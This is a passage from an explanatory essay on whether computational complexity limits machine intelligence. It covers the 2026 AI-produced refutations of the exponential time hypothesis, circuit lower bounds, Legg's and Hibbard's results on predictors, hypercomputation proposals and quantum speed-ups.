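Since OpenAI's paper gives no constant, other researchers have worked out the thresholds from the proofs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated when OpenAI's algorithms stop trying every assignment. Szeider also confirmed that the theorem OpenAI checked by computer correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated when Anthropic's algorithm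 overtakes the best earlier ones.

| Algorithm and formulas | No gain below about | Compared with | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, main text | 2^(10¹⁰) variables | Trying every assignment | Szeider |
| OpenAI, appendix | 2^131,071 variables and brackets | Trying every assignment | Szeider |
| OpenAI, appendix, few brackets per variable | 2^(10⁹) variables and brackets | Trying every assignment | Dias and Lima |
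| Anthropic, as many brackets as variables | 2^33,858 brackets | Best earlier algorithms | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables | Best earlier algorithms | Majdoddin |

The two figures for OpenAI's appendix differ because Szeider's is the size at which the algorithm first does anything other than exhaustive search, while Dias and Lima's is the size at which its proven running time falls below 2ⁿ.

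A news article on the result, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), put the crossover for Anthropic's algorithm at more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables and attributed this figure to Anthropic's own analysis. Majdoddin reports a different remark from Anthropic's paper, that the bound beats trying every assignment only when log m is greater than 8,000, where m is the number of brackets. That means about 10²⁴⁰⁸ brackets if the logarithm is to base 2, or 10³⁴⁷⁴ if it is natural. Voss's figure is closer to Majdoddin's 2^33,858, which is about 10¹⁰¹⁹². But Majdoddin's figure applies only to formulas with as many brackets as variables, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is far too low for 3-SAT in general.

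Better engineering could reduce these numbers, but probably not to a useful size. Majdoddin lowered the 2^33,858 to about 2^420 and the general figure to an estimated 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). Majdoddin also showed that no algorithm with the same design as Anthropic's, however well tuned, can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Recht calls methods like these, which take too long to run for anyone to use them in this universe, "galactic algorithms". Both companies acknowledge in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

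### A limit that fell without practical effect

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis weakens the bounding argument where it relies on expert belief. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes, written two years earlier, on why theorists believe various problems are hard. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find fast algorithms, which Gasarch described as worth noting but not mathematical evidence. Gasarch found a further reason for believing P ≠ NP more compelling: a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Conjectures about the exact running time of a single problem often lack such support, so the refutation is a better reason to doubt them than to doubt P ≠ NP.

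A critic can also fall back on a weaker assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. The paper proves it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this claim, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) however small ε is. Many lower bounds that depended on the old hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form. For example, if a translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of size s² of another problem, the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an algorithm that solves the other problem in 2^(N^0.49) steps on instances of size N.

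The Satisfiability Hypothesis, if true, would restore most of the support for premise 3 of the bounding argument, that the best agent solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals. The hypothesis rules out any algorithm as fast as 2^(n^0.99) steps for n variables. Even with such an algorithm, an agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power could handle only about 60 variables instead of 50. But the Satisfiability Hypothesis is unproven too, and it is also a claim about how running time grows with the number of variables, so it sets no minimum time at 50 variables or any other size.

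The refutation changed nothing for machines that people can build. A 3-SAT formula that was too hard for every computer on 25 October was still too hard a week later, and the solvers that engineers use on industrial formulas had never depended on the hypothesis. Computational Complexity points out that the new method also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating the cities into a 3-SAT formula produces too many variables. People who think complexity sets no cap on machine intelligence therefore can't cite the October result as evidence that machines have become better at solving hard problems. It does support them on a narrower point, that what is proved about growth can change completely while the abilities of every real machine stay the same.

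### Finite machines do not scale by themselves

The table in the fixed-size proof doesn't cover inputs of size N + 1, so handling longer inputs requires a new table. A Turing machine, by contrast, runs the same program on inputs of every length, using more tape as needed. Theorists call computation non-uniform when each input size may have a different machine. Some people object that the non-uniform model is the wrong way to think about computers, whose great advantage is that a program keeps working when the owner adds memory.

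The objection is right about lookup tables, which are a device for the proof and a poor model of intelligence. A table of the shortest tours for every map of up to 20 cities contains no method for a map of 21. But an ordinary computer can run a short program that tries every tour. The same program can run on a laptop or a supercomputer, both of which are finite-state machines, and the supercomputer can handle more cities. Neither machine scales by itself, but people can keep building larger ones.

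Practical intelligence grows partly through added resources. *10 quick takes about AGI* gives the example of chess and Go programs, which play better when they can run longer and search further ahead. People also extend what a brain of fixed size can do by using paper and dividing work among colleagues. To reach a given level of performance, a machine only has to be large enough for that level. It doesn't have to work for inputs of every length.

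Even so, where running time grows exponentially, a far more powerful machine can handle only slightly larger inputs. One commenter on the post suggested that this combinatorial explosion could be a soft limit on intelligence, because intelligence is ultimately a search through possible answers. Someone replied that people design engines and computer processors without trying every possible design, and that evolution produced neither in billions of years of trial and error. These examples are good evidence that some problems with vast numbers of possible solutions have a structure that a clever designer can exploit, but they don't show that all such problems do. The person who replied also accepted that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some cryptographic algorithms.

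## How large a finite machine must be

A critic can accept that some finite machine answers every input up to a given length and still object that the machine may be too large to build. Pointing out that real inputs are finite doesn't answer this objection because, unlike an argument from complexity classes alone, the objection is about machines of a definite size.

### Tables that do not fit

A table that covers every 300-bit input has 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 20 billion entries. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (Bill Hibbard, 2008) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can hold 10⁹⁰ bits, which is too few for the table even at one bit per entry. If each atom stored one entry, a table could cover inputs of about 265 bits, the length of a 33-letter phrase in an ordinary text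 file, and doubling the number of atoms would add only one bit to that length.

But a table can be far larger than a problem requires. A 3-SAT formula with 16 variables and 20 clauses takes 300 bits to write down, with four bits to name each variable and a fifth to mark whether it is negated. A table for all such formulas would not fit in the universe, but a laptop can try all 65,536 assignments for any one of them in a few milliseconds. To argue that a machine would have to be too large, a critic must therefore establish a minimum size that applies to every possible design.

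### A table of every conversation

Aaronson applied the table argument to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a program. People usually judge each other within seconds, so Aaronson set a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits on the whole exchange. A table could then list every possible conversation history and what a particular person would do next in each case. It would have more than 2 to the power 10²⁰ entries, nearly all for gibberish, but it would be finite, so a finite-state machine could use it.

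This was a reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that computers can't do everything human mathematicians do. Because the table exists, no theorem about what is computable can show that machines must fail the test. Penrose had answered that a computer with such a table would be right only by an absurdly unlikely accident. Aaronson thought this answer abandoned the original idea of judging machines by their behaviour, since it relied on what was inside the machines.

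Aaronson thought Penrose would do better to conjecture that every program able to pass the Turing test is about as inefficient as a lookup table, whose size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If that were true, no computer in the observable universe could simulate a brain.

This is why Aaronson thinks the line between polynomial and exponential growth matters here. The difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the details of the technology, while the line between finite and infinite is too coarse, because it puts an efficient program in the same category as a table too large to build. Some philosophers also use the polynomial line to decide whether a program understands what it says. They argue that a giant table would need no understanding, but a compact program would have to contain concepts and be able to learn and reason. Aaronson was reluctant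 to take a position on that.

There is good evidence against the conjecture. A brain holds conversations with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, so anyone who thinks a computer can imitate neurons with reasonable resources must reject it. Language models that anyone can download also hold long conversations. They fit on a single hard disk, and their files don't double in size with each further bit of conversation. But they don't settle whether the conjecture holds for the most demanding versions of the test, which Aaronson allowed to include skills such as dancing and playing music.

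### Circuits and the class P/poly

Running time is a poor measure of how hard a finite problem is, because a machine can look up the answer in a table as soon as it has read the input. Stockmeyer and Meyer (2002) therefore also count the machine's parts in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*.

A finite machine can be modeled as a Boolean circuit, which is a network of gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one, by a rule such as "and" (1 if both inputs are 1) or "exclusive or" (1 if exactly one of them is). Later gates can use that output, but the network has no loops, so each gate operates only once per computation. The number of gates therefore measures both the amount of hardware and the number of basic operations. A circuit that adds two 150-bit numbers needs about 750 gates, five for each column of the sum. A table of every such sum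 would have 2³⁰⁰ entries.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a separate circuit for each input length n. This model of computation is called non-uniform because the circuit for 101 bits need not resemble the one for 100. The class P/poly contains every problem for which the number of gates needed grows at most polynomially with n. Equivalently, it contains every problem that a polynomial-time Turing machine can solve when given "advice", a string of polynomial length that depends on n but not on the particular input.

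Every problem in P is also in P/poly, because a circuit with about T log T gates can simulate a Turing machine that runs for T steps. But P/poly also contains some undecidable problems. In one example, the input is a row of n ones, and the problem is to decide whether the nth computer program ever stops. There is only one input of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough, though no algorithm can supply that bit for every n.

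Even if P ≠ NP, a different small circuit for 3-SAT might exist for each input length, so the bounding argument needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP to apply the hardness of 3-SAT to finite machines. Most theorists doubt that such circuits exist. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if they did, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level.

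### Most functions need enormous circuits

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that small circuits are the exception, by counting. A yes-or-no function of n bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. Now count the circuits with s gates. Each gate follows one of 16 rules and takes its two inputs from at most n + s places, so there are at most

(16(n + s)²)ˢ

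circuits. If s is much smaller than 2ⁿ/n, this is far less than the number of functions, and most functions have no circuit of that size. Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that about 2ⁿ/n gates are also enough for any function when n is large.

Even with the best design, a typical function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates. For 300-bit inputs, that is about 7 × 10⁸⁷ gates, only about 300 times fewer than the number of entries in the function's table. Circuits with 10⁸⁰ gates can compute at most 2^(5.4 × 10⁸²) different functions, a negligible share of the 2^(2 × 10⁹⁰) that exist.

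However, the answers of a typical function look like coin flips. They follow no rule that anyone could learn from examples, so a machine that can't compute the function lacks little that people would call intelligence. Shannon's argument also doesn't identify any particular hard function, and it doesn't rule out that every useful task is an exception, as addition is.

### A problem with 610 symbols

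Stockmeyer and Meyer did identify a particular hard problem, in a result that appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis. The problem is to decide whether sentences in a simple logical language are true. The sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. The language has notation for comparing numbers, adding a constant to a number, and stating that a number belongs to a set. It also has "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". One true sentence is "for every set S, there exists a number greater than every member of S".

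An algorithm can decide whether each sentence in this language is true, given enough time. The language has 63 symbols, so each symbol takes six bits and a sentence of 610 symbols takes 3,660 bits. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any circuit that decides this for all sentences of up to 610 symbols has more than 10¹²⁵ gates.

They chose that number because a universe with a radius of 20 billion light years could hold at most 10¹²⁵ tightly packed protons, each 10⁻¹⁵ metres across. So the circuit would not fit even if each gate were as small as a proton. Astronomers now put the radius of the observable universe at about 46 billion light years, which leaves room for up to 7 × 10¹²⁵ protons. But with one more symbol, 611 in all, the paper's general formula gives more than 10¹²⁷ gates, which is still too many to fit.

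The proof resembles a paradox about "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables", a phrase that names the integer in eighteen. It has four steps:

1. By Shannon's counting argument, some functions of 430 bits are too complex for any circuit made of 2⁴²⁰ gates of one standard type. List all functions of 430 bits in a fixed order and let f be the first one that is too complex.
2. The logical language can describe circuits as sets of numbers. For any 430-bit input x, a sentence of 610 symbols can therefore state that f gives the answer 1 for x.
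3. A fairly small circuit can write out this sentence for any x.
4. If another circuit could decide the sentences with too few gates, joining the two would give a circuit for f that is smaller than any circuit for f can be. So no such circuit exists.

Stockmeyer and Meyer worked out the constants in an exponential lower bound and showed that it can take effect at a modest input length. They expected similar calculations to succeed for most of the exponential lower bounds that theorists had proved. Complexity theory can therefore set limits on real machines, but this limit required a calculation beyond identifying the problem's complexity class.

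Even a circuit that uses random bits, and has at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each sentence, needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates for sentences of up to 614 symbols. But a circuit that is always right on most sentences and wrong on the rest might be far smaller. Stockmeyer and Meyer could show only that a circuit with at most 10¹²¹ mistakes needs at least 10¹²⁴ gates. If it had fewer, adding a table of corrections would produce an error-free circuit smaller than their bound allows. There are about 10¹⁰⁹⁸ strings of 610 symbols, so 10¹²¹ mistakes would be a negligible share. They did not know whether even a fixed percentage of the sentences had to be hard.

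This gap matters for the bounding argument because people don't expect an intelligent agent to decide every possible sentence. An agent that decided nearly all of them and admitted that it couldn't decide the rest would be an extraordinary logician, and the theorem doesn't show that it would need a large machine.

### What is known about useful tasks

For most useful tasks, nobody has proved either that small circuits exist or that they don't. According to Stockmeyer and Meyer, the best lower bound for any problem in NP in 2002 was about 3n gates for an n-bit input. For a 3,660-bit input, that is about 11,000 gates, a tiny part of a modern chip. Deciding the logical sentences of the same length takes more than 10¹²⁵ gates. A proof that some NP problem needs more than polynomially many gates would also prove P ≠ NP, which remains unproven.

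Theorists have proved much stronger bounds for restricted kinds of circuit, but proving that one type of machine must be enormous doesn't show that every type must be. For example, a circuit made only of "and", "or" and "not" gates in a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many gates to tell whether the number of 1s in its input is odd, even if each gate can take any number of inputs. An ordinary circuit with no limit on layers can do this for an n-bit input with n − 1 "exclusive or" gates.

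For very small machines, one can find exact limits by testing all of them. The Wolfram Institute's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* does this for the 4,096 Turing machines with two internal states and two tape symbols. Together they compute 189 different functions that give an answer for every input. For eight of these functions, no machine of that size takes less than about 2n² steps on the worst n-bit input. But a larger machine might be faster, and the method soon becomes impractical because there are about 10 trillion machines with five states.

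Brains provide some evidence that the machines needed for useful tasks aren't impossibly large. If a person can do a task, the smallest physical system that can do it is no larger than a brain. There is no such evidence for tasks that no person or computer has yet done.

### Predictors that must grow

Shane Legg found a different way in which more capable machines must be larger (*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, 2006). He studied programs that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each bit before seeing it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or predictor here is the length of the shortest program for it, regardless of running time. This is the K in Legg and Hutter's formula.

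Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts, so it gets every bit wrong. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor.

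Legg also proved that for every n, some predictor only slightly more complex than n learns all these sequences. So this ability comes in levels without a top, and each level requires a longer program. (Legg showed too that, beyond some level, no fixed system of mathematical axioms can prove that any particular predictor has reached it.)

But the sequences that require larger predictors take an extremely large number of steps to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, beyond some point, always takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. When n is above 400, 2ⁿ exceeds 10¹²⁰, Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the universe has performed. Hibbard concluded that this predictor could learn any sequence that our universe can generate.

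The predictor, however, takes very long to run. After reading n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches the sequence so far to predict the next bit. It needs about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the 101st bit. In a finite universe, then, limited computing power is a much greater obstacle to predicting everything than the length of the program.

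Legg's theorem also does not imply the reverse, that a more complex program must be more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* criticises this inference in a similar argument about the halting problem. Even if solving all cases up to complexity N requires a complexity of about N, adding complexity need not add ability. Random bits would make a program more complex without improving its mathematics. Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which advanced civilisations develop. This program would be very simple in Legg's sense but would need an enormous amount of memory and time to run.

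### Prediction games between finite machines

Hibbard used a prediction game to measure intelligence. In each round, a predictor and an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time, having seen each other's earlier choices. The predictor wins if the choices match, and otherwise the evader wins. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard adapted the game to finite-state machines, because physics suggests that the universe holds only a finite amount of information. An agent's level is the largest m for which it eventually stops making errors against every evader with up to m states.

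Hibbard proved that for any given level, some finite-state agent reaches it, but that every finite-state agent has a finite level. An agent can reach level m by simulating all the evaders with up to m states and discarding each one that makes a choice different from its opponent's. A finite machine can do this because there are finitely many such evaders. The agent's level is still finite because a larger evader can simulate the agent and always choose the opposite bit.

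The size of machine needed for each level follows from game theorists' work on the same game, which they call matching pennies. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) showed that a machine needs roughly 2ᵏ states to predict opponents with k states almost perfectly when k is large. Since 2ᵏ states take only k bits of memory, each further level on Hibbard's scale requires at least about one more bit.

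That requirement is larger than it sounds, because an opponent's number of states also doubles with each bit of its own memory. The table applies Neyman and Spencer's threshold to opponents of different sizes. The figures are approximate because the theorem is asymptotic.

| Opponent's memory | Opponent's states | Memory needed to predict every such opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | About 1,000 bits |
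| 30 bits | 1.1 × 10⁹ | About 130 megabytes |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | About 140 terabytes |
| 300 bits | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | About 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits |

The last row is twice Lloyd's estimate of what the universe can store. So Hibbard's scale has no mathematical upper limit, but if Lloyd is right, physics would limit any real machine to a level of around 10⁹⁰. The numbering of levels has no deep meaning. Hibbard also proposed a version for Turing machines, which ranks agents by how fast the running times of the opponents they defeat can grow. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), by Hibbard and Samuel Alexander, calls the original measure of that growth "somewhat arbitrary" and considers alternatives.

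Critics who expect diminishing returns can find support in results for machines below the threshold. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a polynomially larger machine has no advantage in the limit. In matching pennies, a machine with k¹⁰⁰ states has 100 times as much memory as one with k states, yet its average result against the smaller machine approaches an even split as k grows.

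This holds only if the smaller machine's owner plays as well as possible, which means choosing its strategy at random. Also, the only weakness a player can exploit in matching pennies is predictability. Hibbard notes that a player who makes truly random choices wins half the rounds against any opponent. Flipping a coin is therefore enough to break even with a genius, so breaking even at this game doesn't show that two players are equally intelligent.

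Against opponents that play less well, extra memory can be decisive. In software experiments that Hibbard reported in 2008, two players used lookup tables to learn each other's habits. Each player's table grew after a win and shrank after a loss. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the memory and kept it. The rules helped to produce this result, since each win gave the winner more memory, which helped it win again. When Hibbard made the players choose at random more often, neither could keep all the memory.

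## Hypercomputation, quantum computers and other appeals to physics

Walsh aimed the bounding argument at machines that follow traditional models of computation. Critics can give the finite-machine reply, that complexity classes do not impose the bound on ordinary machines, because a problem's class does not imply that a given computer will fail on the inputs it receives. Or they can appeal to physics, accepting the bound for ordinary machines but looking for an unusual machine that escapes it.

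Appeals to physics and the finite-machine reply depend on different evidence. A proof that nobody can build a large quantum computer would defeat some appeals to physics but would not affect the finite-machine reply. A proof that 3-SAT with 1,000 variables needs more gates than the universe has atoms would seriously weaken the finite-machine reply for problems of that size, but it would not rule out a machine that isn't made of gates.

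In a 2017 answer to Walsh, Yampolskiy wrote that most limits from complexity are "only problems with our current models of computation", and that switching to quantum computing, or to some perhaps undiscovered form of hypercomputation, avoids them. One sentence earlier, Yampolskiy had accepted that undecidable problems will stay undecidable and pointed out that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve them. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, since a hypercomputer is by definition a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. The earlier remark is the better argument, and it doesn't depend on new physics.

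In *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, Syropoulos (2009) thinks that hypercomputation is probably feasible in our universe, and that nobody can therefore set limits to intelligence without citing a specific physical law. Syropoulos counts, for example, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem as the solution of a noncomputable problem, because a Turing machine that tested every case would never finish. But a Turing machine could instead search through possible proofs, and it would eventually reach a correct one. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, so a single yes-or-no question such as whether Fermat's last theorem is true cannot be.

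Syropoulos also cites trial-and-error machines, which may change their answer any number of times, provided that the last one is right. An ordinary computer can already handle the halting problem this way by printing "no", running the program, and printing "yes" if the program stops. Its last answer is always correct, but a user who sees "no" can't tell from the output whether that answer is final.

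### Infinitely many steps in two seconds

The simplest imaginary hypercomputer is the accelerating machine, or Zeno machine. It takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, then a quarter, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a program ever stops, the machine would run it and raise a flag if it stopped. If the flag was still down after two seconds, that would mean the program never stops.

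But suppose such a machine switches a lamp on or off at every step. There is no last step, so its rules don't determine whether the lamp is on at the end. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, argues that a designer must either leave the machine without a final state, and therefore without an answer, or give it one and create a contradiction. Müller also looked for special rules to cover cases that look like exceptions, such as a flag that moves at most once, and found none that worked.

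The physical objection is harder to answer. Most physicists consider it meaningless to talk about times shorter than the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Aaronson points out in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that a Zeno machine would reach that limit in fewer than 150 steps.

Aaronson makes a similar objection to analog computers that store numbers with unlimited precision. In 1979 Arnold Schönhage showed that a machine able to do exact arithmetic and rounding on such numbers, one operation per step, could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The machine would pack exponentially many bits into one number. But physicists have good evidence for the holographic bound, which limits the information in any region to about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface. A region with a surface of one square metre could not hold one bit for each possible assignment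 of true or false to 230 variables.

Other proposals use everyday physics. According to computing folklore, if someone fixes pegs between two glass plates and dips them in soapy water, the soap film forms the shortest network that connects the pegs. Finding that network is NP-hard. Aaronson tried the experiment with plates, copper rods and soap. With three or four pegs the film usually formed the shortest network, but not always, and it did worse with more pegs. A film can settle into a shape that no small change would shorten, even if a shorter network exists, just as a rock can sit in a mountain crevice without rolling up and over to the valley.

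### Time dilation and black holes

Because of relativity, a traveller could wait less time for a computation without using a faster computer. The traveller would leave a computer running on Earth, fly away at nearly the speed of light, and return having aged less than the computer. If the computer needs 40 trillion years to try every assignment for 100 variables and the traveller wants to wait only 40 years, the ship's clock must run a trillion times slower than clocks on Earth. The ship's kinetic energy would then be about a trillion times the energy equivalent of its own mass, and each additional variable would double that energy. Aaronson adds that the fuel tank would become exponentially large, so fuel from its far end would take exponentially long to arrive.

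Malament–Hogarth spacetimes would make the gain infinite. In these solutions of Einstein's equations, a computer can travel along a path that lasts forever by its own clock, while an observer elsewhere sees the whole path within a finite time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. If no signal has arrived by a certain moment, the observer knows that the program never stops. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports Hogarth's proof that such a machine could decide every Σ₁ problem. In Σ₁ problems, such as the halting problem, a finite search can confirm every "yes" answer but may never confirm a "no".

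In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi defend a design that uses a rotating black hole. The observer falls in while the computer stays outside, and they argue that the observer need not die to learn the answer. They limit their claim to what an idealised device could compute under one chosen theory, general relativity without quantum mechanics, which they distinguish from what a device could compute given everything known about the universe.

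*The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) objects that these spacetimes violate the cosmic censorship hypothesis, which holds roughly that singularities are hidden from outside view. Aaronson considers singularities a minor problem compared with quantum effects, which most papers on the subject did not discuss.

Borsten and Kim (2026) analyze those effects in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*. A black hole slowly evaporates, so it would not last for the infinite time the computer needs. Feeding it radiation at its own temperature could preserve it, but would also expose the computer to that radiation. Particles energetic enough to destroy the computer are exponentially rare at that temperature, but over infinite time one would almost surely arrive. The observer would probably burn up too, at the black hole's inner horizon. Parts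 of this analysis rely on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity.

Borsten and Kim also derive a general limit. In ordinary flat spacetime, an observer who can survive a temperature T can multiply the computer's running time by at most e^(πTτ) during a time τ, in physicists' natural units. The limit exists because an accelerating observer feels heat, which increases with acceleration. It is very loose: for an observer who can survive 300 kelvin, it allows a factor of about e to the power 10¹⁴ for each second, at an acceleration nearly 10²² times that of gravity on Earth. The heat therefore rules out an infinite gain, but the amount of fuel needed prevents a large finite gain long before the heat matters.

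Even with infinite time, a computer would need unlimited memory to decide the halting problem. Borsten and Kim note that without unlimited memory, a machine is only a finite automaton, however long it runs. Quantum gravity appears to limit memory too.

Hogarth wrote a dialogue in which an enthusiast argues that anyone who dismisses hypercomputers because they don't fit into our universe must also dismiss Turing machines. Aaronson disagrees, because theorists can translate theorems about Turing machines into statements about real computers. His example is Stockmeyer and Meyer's proof about sentences of 610 symbols. Nobody has done the same for theorems about hypercomputers.

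### Messages from the future

A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that leads back into its own past. Nobody knows whether such paths can exist. Creating one seems to require exotic conditions, such as negative energy density.

In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that only consistent histories could occur. Suppose a machine receives a number from the future that encodes an assignment for a 3-SAT formula. If the assignment makes the formula true, the machine sends the same number back in time. Otherwise it sends the next number, returning to 0 after the last. With three variables there are eight candidates, numbered 0 to 7. If only number 5 works, the machine can't have received 2, because it would have sent 3. In the only consistent history, it receives and sends 5, so the answer appears without anyone having searched for it. Deutsch also allowed histories that are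 consistent only in their probabilities. For example, a time traveller who would kill a grandparent is born with probability one half.

The computing power of such a machine depends on the size of the computation inside the loop. In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, Aaronson and Watrous (2008) assumed Deutsch's rule and a computation of polynomial size. They proved that both ordinary and quantum computers could then efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains all of NP and is probably much larger, but every problem in it is decidable, so this would not be hypercomputation.

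Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, proved that a computer with no limit on its size that could receive messages from its own future could solve the halting problem and everything that reduces to it, but nothing more. In their design, if a program stops, the only consistent message from the future is a complete record of its run. If the program never stops, the message is an unfinished record of random length, two steps long on average. An unfinished record therefore shows that the program runs forever.

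These results depend heavily on Deutsch's rule. Under a rival rule from Seth Lloyd and colleagues, a computer with a polynomial-size time loop would solve a class of problems that theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE. A history in which the computer never switches on may also be consistent, and Deutsch's rule doesn't guarantee that the useful history would happen instead.

### What quantum computers can do

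Unlike the other machines, quantum computers exist, and they need no physics beyond standard quantum mechanics. They can't compute anything a Turing machine can't, because a Turing machine can simulate any of them, given enough time. Measuring a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, yields only a 0 or a 1. But a qubit can seem to store infinite information, because its state corresponds to a point on a sphere, which has infinitely many points. The idea that quantum computers can compute the uncomputable comes partly from this impression.

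Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, reject quantum hypercomputation for similar reasons. They name Yampolskiy among the writers who expected quantum computers to hasten a singularity, and conclude that quantum technology offers no clear path to superintelligence. They assume in part of their argument that a quantum route would have to compute something uncomputable. That is doubtful, because a machine can become far more capable without doing so.

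Yampolskiy's claim is more plausible if it is about speed. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring, and no one has published a comparable algorithm for ordinary computers. Nobody knows whether quantum computers can also solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. A quantum computer's state can involve all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables at once, but measuring it yields just one of them at random, so the algorithm must first make the right one likely.

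Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1994 that a quantum computer needs about √N checks to find one item among N if it uses no information about how the items are arranged. Lov Grover then found an algorithm that achieves this. For a formula with 100 variables, it reduces the number of checks from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰. At a billion checks a second, that cuts the time from 40 trillion years to 13 days. But the best ordinary algorithm, which uses the structure of the formula, takes about seven minutes.

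A quantum algorithm can also use a problem's structure. Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed an adiabatic algorithm, which slowly changes a physical system until its lowest-energy state encodes a solution. In their early tests, the running time appeared to grow polynomially on some hard problems, but they only tested n up to about 20. Others later constructed 3-SAT formulas on which the standard version takes exponential time.

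### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

A theorem from November 2026 rules out large quantum speed-ups in one setting. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured it more than 15 years earlier, and the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved it with a research system that runs a non-public Anthropic model. The theorem concerns the number of looks, or times a computer reads its input. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long random string of 0s and 1s after T looks. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an ordinary computer can then work out, on almost every string, roughly how likely the quantum computer is to answer "yes". This takes the ordinary computer at most about Tᵏ looks, for some fixed k, so its disadvantage is polynomial and not exponential.

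The ordinary computer does this by reading the most important bits first. The probability of a "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the string, with a degree of at most 2T. PSI gives the example

0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

where each x is 0 or 1. Flipping x₄ changes the value by 0.5, and flipping any other bit changes it by at most 0.2, so the computer reads x₄ first. It then looks for the most influential bit in what remains, and continues until the value hardly varies. Aaronson and Ambainis had already shown that this method works if an influential bit always exists, however long the string. PSI proved that one does, unless the polynomial is already almost constant.

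Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the result does not rule out a quantum advantage, although some people took it that way. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, because that relies on a repeating pattern, which random strings almost never have. It also doesn't affect simulations of physics and chemistry. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential speed-ups are possible even on random inputs when the task is to find something rather than answer yes or no.

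The theorem also doesn't settle whether quantum computers can solve 3-SAT quickly, because any computer can read a whole formula quickly and the hard part is deciding whether it can be satisfied. Current knowledge about quantum computers therefore supports only a weak version of Yampolskiy's claim. They avoid the apparent limits on some problems with the right structure, but nobody has shown that they do so on NP-complete problems.

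### Minds as sequences of finite machines

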